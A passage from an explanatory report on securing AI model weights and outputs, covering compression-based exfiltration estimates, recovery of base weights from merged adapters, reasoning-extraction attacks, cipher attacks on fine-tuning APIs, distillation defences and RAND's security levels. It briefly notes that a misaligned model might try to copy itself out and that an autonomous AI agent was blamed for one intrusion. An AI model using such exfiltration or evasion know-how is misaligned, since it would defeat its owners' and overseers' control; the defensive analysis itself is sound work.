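Size also matters to a thief who has broken into a large company's servers, if the owner limits or watches the outgoing data. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimated how long exfiltration, the removal of the weights from the owner's systems, would take. In their scenario, the thief can read the unencrypted weights on an inference server but can send them out only within the model's normal traffic to its users. The time in days is

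T = M·c / (E·N·s),

where

- M is the size of the model in bits,
- c is the compressed size as a fraction of the original size,
- E is the number of bits the server sends to each user per day,
- N is the number of user accounts the thief controls,
- s is the share of the traffic to those accounts that can carry weights.

If the owner has a probability p of detecting the theft on any given day, the thief finishes undetected with probability

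(1 − p)^T.

Brown and colleagues based their example on a model similar to GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters, so M = 2.88 × 10¹³. They assumed N = 200,000, s = 0.1 and p = 0.001. If each user receives ten pages of text a day, E is 240,000 bits. The thief can then send 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day, so sending the uncompressed model takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Compressing the model to 1/32 of its size first reduces this to 187.5 days.

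The table also applies the same formula to users who receive other kinds of output. Brown and colleagues describe the video row as a hypothetical future use.

| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days, 0.2% success | 187.5 days, 83% success |
| The text and one image | 118 days, 89% | 3.7 days, 99.6% |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days, 99.4% | 4.5 hours, over 99.9% |
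| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours, over 99.9% | 7 minutes, over 99.9% |

Compression makes the most difference when the server sends only text. One image a day multiplies the traffic by 51, which helps the thief more than compressing the model by a factor of 32. With images, the thief would probably succeed even without compression.

These percentages depend heavily on p, which is a guess. If the owner had a 1% chance of noticing each day, the compressed text-only theft would succeed 15% of the time instead of 83%, although the compressed theft with images would still succeed 96% of the time. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that p stays the same however much the thief sends. That is hard to believe for the bottom row, where a thief who takes the entire model in seven minutes has the same daily chance of being noticed as one who spends six months on it. The formula also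 leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the owner's servers, which the owner might notice.

The scenario also excludes easier ways to steal the weights. An attacker with an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer the uncompressed model in 48 minutes, and an insider could copy it to a hard drive without compressing it.

### How small a useful copy can be

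Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model has to stay easy to run. A thief doesn't have this constraint, so they can compress the weights much further, rebuild the full-size matrices on their own computers, and retrain the model to repair some of the damage from compression.

Brown and colleagues tried this on two open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B. They split each weight matrix into small groups and replaced each group with the closest entry in a codebook, a list of typical groups. For example, a group of eight 16-bit weights takes up 128 bits. With a codebook of 256 entries, the number of the closest entry takes 8 bits, or 1 bit per weight, not counting the codebook itself. A second codebook can encode the remaining error using another bit per weight.

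The table shows the results after retraining. MMLU is a general-knowledge test with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25. The fourth column shows how much of the original model's advantage over a randomly initialised one the copy kept. The last column shows the average cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score | Advantage kept | Loss on web text |
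|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | 100% | 3.28 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 97% | 3.33 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 95% | 3.69 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 74% | 4.27 |
| | Random weights | 25.6 | 0% | 6.07 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | 100% | 2.55 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 88% | 2.81 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 78% | 3.16 |
| | 1.52 | 48.5 | 49% | 3.22 |
| | Random weights | 27.4 | 0% | 6.0 |

As a control, shown in the random-weights rows, Brown and colleagues gave models with random weights the same retraining. Those models scored little better than guessing, so the retraining didn't teach the compressed models what they needed for the test. Their knowledge must have come from the original's weights. The smaller model's retraining used only 1 billion tokens, about 0.014% of the 7 trillion in its original training. If the original training had cost $100 million, the same fraction of that cost would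 be about $14,000.

At 1.15 bits, Qwen2-1.5B lost only 1.6 points on MMLU, whereas a version compressed to that size with AQLM, a standard method, scored no better than guessing. But the better copy's loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which means the probability it gave the correct next token fell by about a third on (geometric) average. Compression had damaged the model's knowledge less than its command of language, and a thief who used the copy for long tasks might notice the difference from the original.

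Qwen2-7B did worse, losing 22 points at 1.52 bits, about half of its advantage over random weights. Brown and colleagues retrained it on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what the smaller model received, so a determined thief could probably do better. At 3.01 bits, their method did no better than AQLM.

The theft scenario assumes compression to 1/32 of the original size, or 0.5 bits per weight, which is less than either Qwen model had in these tests. For a much smaller model, Pythia-70m, the loss began to climb steeply at about 0.5–0.6 bits. At 1.15 bits, where the evidence is better, the text-only theft would take 431 days and succeed 65% of the time.

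Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, which would make 0.5 bits more realistic for a model like GPT-4. Their most striking result is that Llama-3-70B's weights seemed to compress to 0.1 bits with very little error. However, they measured only the squared difference between the original and compressed weights, and didn't test whether the model still worked. The squared difference is also smaller when the weights are smaller, as they tend to be in wider models.

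Information theory gives another reason for doubt. If weights were independent draws from a bell curve, then at b bits per weight no method could reduce the average squared error below

2^(−2b)

times the variance of the weights. That is 20% of the variance at 1.15 bits, 50% at 0.5 bits and 87% at 0.1 bits. Real weights aren't fully independent, and a compressor can exploit any patterns in them, but an accurate copy at 0.1 bits would require very strong patterns. Until someone runs a large model after such compression, 1/32 is an assumption about what a thief could do.

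### What a damaged copy is good for

The thief needs the original model's parameters, but rarely an exact copy of them. Someone who wants to run the model or sell access to it would probably accept the small loss from compressing it to about 1 bit per weight, if compression affects large models as it does Qwen2-1.5B. The thief should also be able to remove refusals, since they have to retrain the model anyway and can choose the examples. Brown and colleagues measured only general knowledge and the prediction of web text, so the evidence for other goals is indirect.

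A suppressed skill might not survive the thief's compression and retraining, which roughly resemble what Lee and colleagues did when they damaged suppressed models and then repaired them. Korean became harder to recover once they had shrunk the weights by 20%, and arithmetic once they had shrunk them by 55%. By the bell-curve formula, compression to 1.15 bits per weight causes about as much squared error as shrinking the weights by 45%, and compression to 0.5 bits about as much as shrinking them by 71%. The comparison is rough, because the errors have different patterns and the thief's retraining text might teach the skill again. Still, a thief who wanted the suppressed skill would be wise to take a larger file.

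The same caution applies to someone who wants to study or attack the original. Even simple rounding to 4 bits damaged most of the features that Duan tracked, although Tsatsos's probes still worked on a 4-bit model. Compression to 1 bit, followed by retraining, could alter the internals much more. Such a copy is also a modified version of the original, like the fine-tuned models that Tan and colleagues attacked, and nobody knows how well jailbreaks would transfer from it to the original.

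Anyone who wants to reuse an existing adapter, or find the small changes made by fine-tuning, needs an even more precise copy, which takes longer to steal. In the text-only scenario, stealing a 4-bit copy takes 1,500 days and succeeds 22% of the time, while stealing an 8-bit copy takes 3,000 days and succeeds 5% of the time. If the server also sends images, these thefts take 29 and 59 days and succeed 97% and 94% of the time, so the thief has much less reason to accept a damaged copy.

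### Recovering secret weights from published ones

An adversary can sometimes get secret weights without breaking into anything, by working backwards from weights that the owner has released. Suppose a company keeps its base model secret but publishes several versions, each fine-tuned with a different adapter that the company has merged into the weights. For any one matrix, version i is

Wᵢ = W + Mᵢ,

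where W is the secret base matrix and Mᵢ is the change from the adapter. Nobody can separate W from Mᵢ by looking at a single version, but several versions share the same W.

The simplest case is one where each adapter changed a single entry. Suppose the three published versions of a matrix are as follows.

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | (8, 2) | (1, 4) |
| Version 2 | (5, 2) | (1, 9) |
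| Version 3 | (5, 0) | (1, 4) |

In every position at least two versions agree, so the base matrix must have the rows (5, 2) and (1, 4).

Real adapters change every entry, so a simple vote wouldn't work. But each Mᵢ has a low rank r, so it changes the matrix along only a few directions. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) uses this to find W. The method's first guess is the average of all the versions. It subtracts the guess from each version and keeps the r strongest directions of the difference as an estimate of Mᵢ. It then subtracts each estimate from its version and averages the results to get a better guess, repeating these steps until the guess stops changing. The attacker doesn't have to know r, because the rank of the difference between two versions can't exceed the sum of their adapters' ranks, and comparing enough pairs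 reveals each adapter's rank.

Horwitz and colleagues needed five versions of each model to recover the base weights of an image classifier and of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. For Stable Diffusion, they used adapters that strangers had published online. For the language model Mistral-7B, they needed 12 versions that had learned from example conversations, or 8 that had also learned from people's preferences between answers. With those 8, the typical error was about 10⁻¹¹, far smaller than a 16-bit format can record, and the recovered model answered almost exactly as the base model did. A group of desktop graphics processors could complete the recovery in under five minutes.

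Such an attack would give the adversary the model as it was before any safety training in the adapters. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence, but they also knew of no company that had released several versions of a secret base model in this way. They chose public base models so that they could check their answers. Their method doesn't work if the company fine-tuned all the weights instead of using adapters, and they expect that case to be the hardest.

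Publishing weights in a disguised form can also fail to protect them. TaylorMLP is a scheme that replaces some of a model's weights with the coefficients of a mathematical series, so that others can run the model without seeing the originals. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) reports an attack that accurately recovered most of the hidden weights in models from the OPT and Llama families, using at most $0.22 of computing per model.

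### Leaks, thefts and near misses

The best-known losses of model weights were leaks by people with authorized access. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 a model called Miqu-70B appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said it was a compressed version of one of the company's older models, leaked by an employee of an early customer. People were still able to run the model in its compressed form.

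Theft by outsiders is harder to document. Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed case up to December 2025, although they mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that theft is rare, because owners may never notice a theft that leaves the original file in place, and may not announce one they do notice.

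Two incidents in 2026 came close to a theft of weights, though no loss was reported. In July an intruder got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models and datasets. In a statement reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, and it attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. In September, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during security testing.

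The closest case to a confirmed theft of weights happened in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs and fine-tunes models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two breaches. In the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, a criminal group stole billing information and secrets, the digital keys that give access to accounts. In the second, intruders compromised an outside cloud provider and used it to reach Fireworks's development machines. A customer can do little to prevent this kind of supply-chain attack.

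Fireworks later acknowledged that a few customers had also lost control of unfinished models. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) says the attackers stole unfinished model weights but associates the wider loss of data with the second breach. If the attackers copied the weights, this was a theft, though apparently not of a leading company's model. None of the three reports identifies the models or explains how far their training had progressed, so the files might have been anything from a nearly complete model to a small adapter for a public one.

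The attackers probably wanted access to the models rather than the weights. 杨 describes their aim as stealing access tokens to resell, a practice that Google's researchers call LLMJacking. The buyers use the models at the victim's expense, and Greig reports that fraudulent charges have exceeded $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million at some organisations. A criminal who only wants to use a model or resell access to it can do so with a stolen key, without moving terabytes of weights or finding the hardware to run them.

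## Access controls on queries, outputs and fine-tuning

A company that sells access to a model has to let outsiders query it, but it can decide who gets access, how much they can send and how much of each output they see. Every restriction also takes something away from honest customers, so it is worth having only if an adversary needs what it removes.

### Probabilities and logit bias

The cheapest attack on the last layer combined two features of OpenAI's API, log-probabilities and the option to bias chosen tokens' logits. Carlini and colleagues suggested that a company could keep both features but refuse requests that combine them. The slower attack, which uses only the biases, would still work, but for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 it would cost about $120,000 instead of the estimated $8,000. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the 2024 results, which blocked the attack or made it more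 expensive.

An API that returns only text makes this kind of recovery much harder still. The attacker then has to estimate each token's probability by sampling, and at any point in a text most tokens are so unlikely that a particular one may not appear in a million samples.

Distillers lose much less from a limit on probabilities, because training on text moves a student model towards the same probabilities, only more slowly. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., 2025) cites work on image recognition in which returning only the top few logits tended to harm distillation. But the campaigns against Claude and GPT collected answers and reasoning, so a limit on probabilities would hardly have affected them.

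Hiding probabilities also hinders an adversary who wants to know whether a particular record was in the training data, since that attack relies on small differences in confidence. It slows a search for jailbreaks too, because the attacker can't see whether a change brought the model slightly closer to complying. The search can still succeed, though. The AI Security Institute defeated commercial filters knowing only whether they had blocked each request.

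Honest customers use log-probabilities to tell when a model is unsure, for example so they can send doubtful cases to a person. They use logit bias to keep certain words out of an answer. Full logits would also let them check whether the company had quietly replaced the model, using the relations that Finlayson and colleagues described. Customers lose these uses when access is restricted, and the restriction is easier to justify as a precaution against better attacks than by the value of the last layer.

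### Limits on each account

Companies also restrict who can use a model and how often. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, but resellers sell it to them. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of proxies, known as transfer stations, and other intermediaries that automatically hide the user's identity. Regional limits are therefore better at keeping out a student in Shanghai than a company that can pay resellers.

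Identity checks make fraudulent accounts harder to open. Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. Some honest applicants will struggle to prove who they are. The checks don't stop criminals who use stolen keys, such as those who resell access to other people's accounts, because the real owners have already passed them.

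A limit on each account's use fails against a large campaign because the campaign can spread its queries over many accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted came from about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. With a limit of 100 exchanges a day, the same accounts could collect all 16 million in a week. To make the campaign last a year, Anthropic would have had to limit each account to fewer than two exchanges a day, and few honest customers would pay for that.

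Banning accounts one at a time doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic found a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each account it lost. A ban's effect depends on how much the distiller has already collected through the account. If Anthropic could close every account after 20 exchanges, a distiller would need 800,000 accounts to collect 16 million exchanges. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许) reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

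Volume limits work much better against adversaries who need more queries. Recovering a large model's parameters by the method of Zheng and colleagues would take around 3 × 10¹⁰ queries even by the optimistic estimate, or more than a million from each of 24,000 accounts. The AI Security Institute's search for jailbreaks took hundreds of thousands of requests, most of them suspicious. But an attacker who has prepared an input on a surrogate model may need to send only one request, which no volume limit will catch.

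### Recognising a campaign

To detect a campaign spread over thousands of accounts, the company has to look at the accounts together. Suppose honest customers send an average of five prompts of a certain kind a day, and a distiller's accounts send six. If the counts are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation for one honest account is √5, or about 2.2, so one extra prompt would not stand out. But 10,000 honest accounts would send about 50,000 such prompts a day, with a standard deviation of √50,000, or about 224. The distiller's 10,000 accounts would send about 60,000, which is 45 standard deviations above the honest total. The contrast would be less extreme in practice because real customers vary more than this and their habits change together.

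The hard part is knowing which accounts to count together. Anthropic identified coordinated accounts partly by their shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It also looks for large numbers of similar prompts that concentrate on a few valuable skills. One of its example prompts asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its full reasoning. Any customer might send that, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are suspicious.

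OpenAI also uses machine learning and human reviewers to identify customers who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one customer would produce.

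All these signs can have innocent explanations. A firm choosing between chatbots might score thousands of their answers, and a researcher might generate synthetic data for a harmless experiment. The Frontier Model Forum says that every distillation method it lists also has benign uses, which makes detection a significant technical challenge. CNAS notes that OpenAI itself offers business customers tools for distilling its models. Proxy networks also make detection harder by mixing distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. A company that shuts down the whole network may cut off people who did not know what else their reseller was doing.

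A distiller can also spread a campaign over several companies, so that each sees only part of it. The agencies describe systems that switch automatically to another route when a company blocks one. If that company shares the internet addresses, payment details and prompt patterns it has found, others can look for the same group before the group has collected much from them. Anthropic says it shares such indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, and that partners who had seen the same actors helped it identify some of the distillers. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026) reports that OpenAI also shares indicators.

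How well sharing works depends on which companies take part. 许 reports Anthropic's warning that distillers will move to a model with weaker protection if some companies stay out. Sharing could also spread mistakes, since a customer whom one company wrongly suspects might lose access to several models.

The companies also have a financial reason not to look too closely for distillers, who are paying customers. According to 许, Anthropic said publicly that it gave up "meaningful revenue" by turning away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $10 million.

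### Hidden and summarised reasoning

A company that can't keep distillers out can still give them less to learn from, especially by hiding the model's reasoning traces. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested how much this weakens a student model. 许 reports that a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. Without the student's score before training, it isn't clear how much training on the summaries improved it.

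In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) also trained student models on the summaries that commercial models show their users. The students gained some ability even though the researchers didn't try to select the most useful examples. Summaries therefore reduce what a distiller gains but don't eliminate it.

The defence also depends on keeping the traces hidden, which OpenAI failed to do consistently in July 2026. In November it published the results of its own test, in which six AI models tried to extract protected reasoning. DoNews gives the following success rates for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and its successor.

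| What the attackers tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from earlier requests | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

日本時事新聞 describes the figures for earlier requests as averages. DoNews attributes the improvement to several measures together, including training the model against such attacks, checking inputs and outputs with classifiers, and separating sessions more strictly. The results don't show which measure mattered most.

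OpenAI saw 16,000 extraction prompts over two days in July. If each had the same chance of success as the test attacks on earlier requests, they would yield about 8,600 traces from GPT-6 Astra and 32 from GPT-6.2 Astra. At the 0.9% rate for current requests, they would yield 144. An attacker could make up for a success rate of 0.2% with enough attempts, but a distiller needs many thousands of traces, and hundreds of failures for each success would give OpenAI many chances to close the account. The improvement would be very large if it held up outside the test. However, the attackers in the test were models chosen by OpenAI, and people with months to look for a new method may do better.

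Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) instead gives an estimate from real use, saying early evidence suggests that the company's new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the estimate counts reasoning tokens, of which distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer. This estimate is more relevant than a laboratory success rate. However, Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the real reduction would be smaller if some distillers had escaped detection.

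Part of Anthropic's defence is to limit where Claude's reasoning can be used. According to 许, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit Claude's record of the conversation, and only the organisation that made a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 can use the resulting reasoning. Some developers had to update their software as a result.

A classifier also blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and 许 says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. Even at a rate this low, it can block more honest requests than attacks, because honest requests greatly outnumber attacks. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a classifier that caught every attack and had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would block about ten honest requests for each attack. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests when the safeguard's false-alarm rate is under 0.1%. The charge makes repeated attacks more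 expensive, but a few honest customers will also pay for requests that were wrongly blocked.

Hiding the model's reasoning doesn't stop an adversary from using the model to grade a student model's attempts, since the grade is part of the answer. It also doesn't protect the last layer's parameters or stop jailbreakers, who need only the final answer. The restriction affects distillers and, unfortunately, customers who want to know what the model is doing.

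O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects on those customers' behalf that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an autonomous agent did. O'Shei accepts that the reasoning isn't always reliable, but argues that it often gives the first sign of an agent going wrong. Without it, users may not notice until the agent has done something destructive, such as deleting files.

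A summary only partly answers this objection. It may omit an odd remark that would have worried the customer, who can't check the summary against the full trace. The company can monitor the hidden reasoning on the customer's behalf, but it doesn't know the customer's business as well and may judge its own model leniently. It could instead show full traces to customers whose identity it has checked thoroughly. That would bring back some of the risk of distillation, though from far fewer accounts.

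### Altered answers

A company could also show the reasoning to everyone but choose the words so that a student learns less from them. Savani and colleagues developed a way to do this, which they call antidistillation sampling. Since the owner doesn't know which student the adversary will train, it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. Let θ be the proxy's parameters and ℓ(θ) its error on some task that the owner wants to protect. A small training step on a candidate token v would move the parameters along the gradient of log p(v), and so change the error in proportion to

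Δ(v) = ∇ℓ(θ)·∇log p(v; θ).

If Δ(v) is positive, training on v makes the proxy worse at the task. Computing a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow, but the same product has another meaning. It is also how fast log p(v) changes when the parameters move along ∇ℓ, the direction that makes the proxy worse. The owner can therefore prepare two copies of the proxy, moved a small distance ε in opposite directions, and compare their predictions:

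Δ(v) ≈ [log p(v; θ + ε∇ℓ) − log p(v; θ − ε∇ℓ)] / (2ε).

Running each copy once gives Δ for every token. At a temperature of 1, the teacher then picks its next token with probability proportional to

p_T(v)·e^(λΔ(v)),

where p_T is the teacher's normal probability and λ sets the strength of the defence. In effect, the teacher writes more like a model that is bad at the task, while staying close to what it would have written anyway.

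For example, suppose the teacher's normal probabilities for three tokens are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their Δ values are −1, 1 and 0, and λ is 0.5. The adjusted probabilities are 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10. The second token is now more likely than the first because it would do a student more harm.

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with a teacher that scored 72% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A student trained on the teacher's ordinary traces reached 52%. Making the teacher's choice of words more random lowered its accuracy by about 4%, but the student still reached about 52%. When antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by the same amount, the student fell to as low as 40%. The proxy and the student came from different model families, Qwen and Llama, so the owner doesn't have to guess which model the adversary is using.

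These students trained on everything the teacher gave them, which real distillers have no reason to do. Allouah and colleagues gave the student a simple countermeasure. It estimates how much each answer would help it on the task and gives the most helpful answers more weight in training. The estimate is the same product as before with its sign reversed, now computed on the student itself. An answer's weight is therefore proportional to e^(−ηΔ), where η sets how selective the student is. If the student's estimates matched the owner's and η equalled λ, the weighting would undo the defence completely:

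p_T·e^(λΔ)·e^(−ηΔ) = p_T.

In the example, the probabilities of 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10 would return to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In practice, the student's estimates differ from the owner's, and the student weights whole answers rather than single tokens. It can therefore recover only part of what the defence removed.

On two sets of mathematics problems, selective students scored about 50% higher against the best existing defences than students that weighted all answers equally (for example, 60% rather than 40%). Allouah and colleagues consider this a lower limit on the leakage, because their students sent no new queries. They conclude that the defences leak much more than earlier tests suggested, but not that they are useless.

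Their own defence combines the teacher with a small proxy student and avoids wording that the teacher finds far more likely than the proxy does. On one of the two problem sets, its time overhead was about 1.6×, compared with 2.9× for the strongest existing method. It also produced more readable traces and protected them nearly as well once the students were selective. With either method, every customer would pay for the extra computing and receive slightly worse reasoning.

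The NSA, CISA and FBI propose subtly altering only the responses to suspected distillers. This spares most customers, but those wrongly suspected would be worse off than if the company had blocked them. A blocked customer knows something is wrong and can complain, while one who receives a subtly worse answer may put it into a product or rely on it in research without ever finding out. The agencies also say that the Chinese companies have sophisticated methods for checking whether the responses they receive contain countermeasures. If so, distillers are more likely than honest customers to notice the changes.

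When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it said that its interventions against distillation would be visible to users, but that a separate safeguard against developing competing models would make the model less effective without notifying them (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected this safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. An organisation affected by mistake would have no obvious way to know.

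### Screening fine-tuning services

The owner of a fine-tuning service can screen the training data, test the tuned model before the customer can use it, and monitor how the customer uses it. These controls make the service a poor choice for an adversary who wants to remove a model's refusals by training it on obviously harmful examples, which is usually easier with an open-weight model.

Reading the data has limits, however, because harmless-looking examples can have harmful effects. A filter for dangerous content would have approved all the encyclopaedia articles that broke the added safeguards in O'Brien and colleagues' models. An honest customer could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards in the same way.

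An adversary can also disguise harmful examples by encoding them. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* reports that encoded content can get past both human reviewers and standard filters. It proposes training probes on the internal activations of fine-tuned models, which reveal the disguised content even when the text doesn't. The probes detected more than 99% of the attacks and also worked on kinds of encoding that weren't in their training data. This defence requires white-box access, which gives the owner an advantage over its customers. An attack designed specifically to fool the probes may do better than those tested.

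Testing the tuned model catches some of what the data screen misses. The owner can give the model the same harmful requests before and after training and withhold it if it refuses fewer of them afterwards. This works whatever the training data looked like, but only for requests that resemble the ones in the test. A model that has learned to misbehave only after a particular phrase would probably pass.

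These controls also delay honest customers and reject some of their datasets. They mostly affect people in medicine, biology and computer security, whose legitimate data resembles the data the filters are meant to block. The model's owner can reduce this burden by checking these customers' identities and giving them more freedom, as long as it keeps monitoring how they use the tuned models. It may prefer not to offer fine-tuning for its most dangerous models, in which case an adversary who wants to train one of them further has to steal the weights.

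## Access controls on stored weights

A company can close a distiller's account, but it can't recall a stolen copy of the weights, monitor its use or fix its flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likens the risks of stolen weights to those of open-weight models, except that stolen weights may come without any of the mitigations.

Controls on stored weights are also the main barrier for models that a company keeps for its own use, since outsiders can't query these.

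### RAND's five security levels

Companies and officials often describe weight security using a scale from RAND (2024), an American research organisation. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* drew on interviews with more than 30 experts and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures below it. (RAND made only minor changes to the report in June 2024.)

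| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection for weights | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted storage, a record of who opened the weights | – |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, tracking of all copies | – |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, except on an isolated network | 2 |
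| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Output limits built into hardware, encryption during computation | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from other networks, or special hardware | 8 |

A layer of defence counts as independent if it should still hold when all the others have failed. RAND's experts largely agreed on the first two security levels but not on the last two. Some thought security level 3 (SL3) was enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

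RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that would let companies reach it by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

### Fewer people and machines with access

A company can start by reducing the number of people who can read the weights. Suppose each of them has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is 63% with 1,000 people and 5% with 50.

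At SL3, RAND would let at most 50 people work with the weights directly, on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Up to 100 could run their own code on the weights through a server that limits its output. Some experts wanted to cut the number with access to the low tens, but others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

Everyone else would use the weights through an interface, which the owner has to check carefully. A function that returns one chosen weight could expose the whole model, because a program can call it a trillion times. RAND's suggested interface for fine-tuning also carries some risk, because it lets trusted researchers send any input vectors and receive the final layer's full results. Zheng and colleagues needed this kind of access to recover a transformer block. Their attack doesn't yet work on whole models, but an owner using this interface should still limit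 the number of queries.

Fewer machines should hold the weights, because each is a place where an attacker could break in. RAND recommends storing them in a few centrally managed locations, on computers with no other use. It also suggests placing a fake copy on a server that no employee can access, so that anyone who opens it sets off an alarm. Many experts doubt that such decoys work.

These measures depend on the software enforcing the permissions and on most authorised people being honest. An attacker who knows an unpublished software flaw may bypass the permissions. A state may be able to recruit or coerce several employees, which would defeat a rule requiring two people to approve each copy. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. They also count AI models as possible insiders, since a misaligned or compromised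 model might try to copy itself out, but their draft has no measures specific to that threat.

### Limits on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data can stop a thief who has already reached the weights. RAND suggests limiting output from the server that runs researchers' own code to less than 1% of the weights' size per year. At SL4, it suggests limiting the total across all connections to about 5% a year. Hardware such as low-bandwidth cables would enforce that limit, so an intruder couldn't remove it by changing the software.

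The table applies both caps to the 1.8-trillion-parameter model from the earlier theft scenario. It assumes that the thief can use the whole allowance.

| Bits per weight in the stolen copy | Size | Time at 1% a year | Time at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 3,600 GB | 100 years | 20 years |
| 4 | 900 GB | 25 years | 5 years |
| 1.15 | 259 GB | 7.2 years | 17 months |
| 0.5 | 113 GB | 3.1 years | 7.5 months |

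RAND advised owners to allow for compression by planning as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than the file. Brown and colleagues later compressed Qwen2-1.5B about fourteenfold with little loss on a knowledge test, so a tenfold allowance now looks reasonable but not generous.

These caps don't suit popular products. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, which adds up to 3 terabytes a day, nearly the size of the model. A protected site limited to 180 gigabytes a year could serve only about 16,000 of these users, so the company would need about 6,000 sites. A thief who got into several sites could also take a different part of the model from each. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits, which some called incredibly useful and others called ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

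A company can still reduce the traffic from the machines that hold the weights. Brown and colleagues suggest generating images and speech elsewhere, so that the language model's servers send only text. They also cite work on inference verification, which checks whether the model would have produced a given answer and so leaves less room for hidden data. If verification cut the share of traffic a thief could use from 10% to 1%, stealing the compressed weights through text alone would take 1,875 days instead of 187.5.

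Caps on outgoing data suit internal models better than public ones because fewer people use them. Thiergart and colleagues would keep each copy of the weights in an enclave, an isolated network within a single building, with a physical limit on outgoing data. Programs inside the enclave could remove reasoning traces from answers or combine results before sending them out. The approach relies on the weights being much larger than the outputs the company needs. It also makes it harder to train one model across several sites, because staff would have to carry large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted drives.

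A limit on network output won't stop an insider who smuggles out a drive or an attacker who finds another copy outside the protected site.

### Encryption during computation

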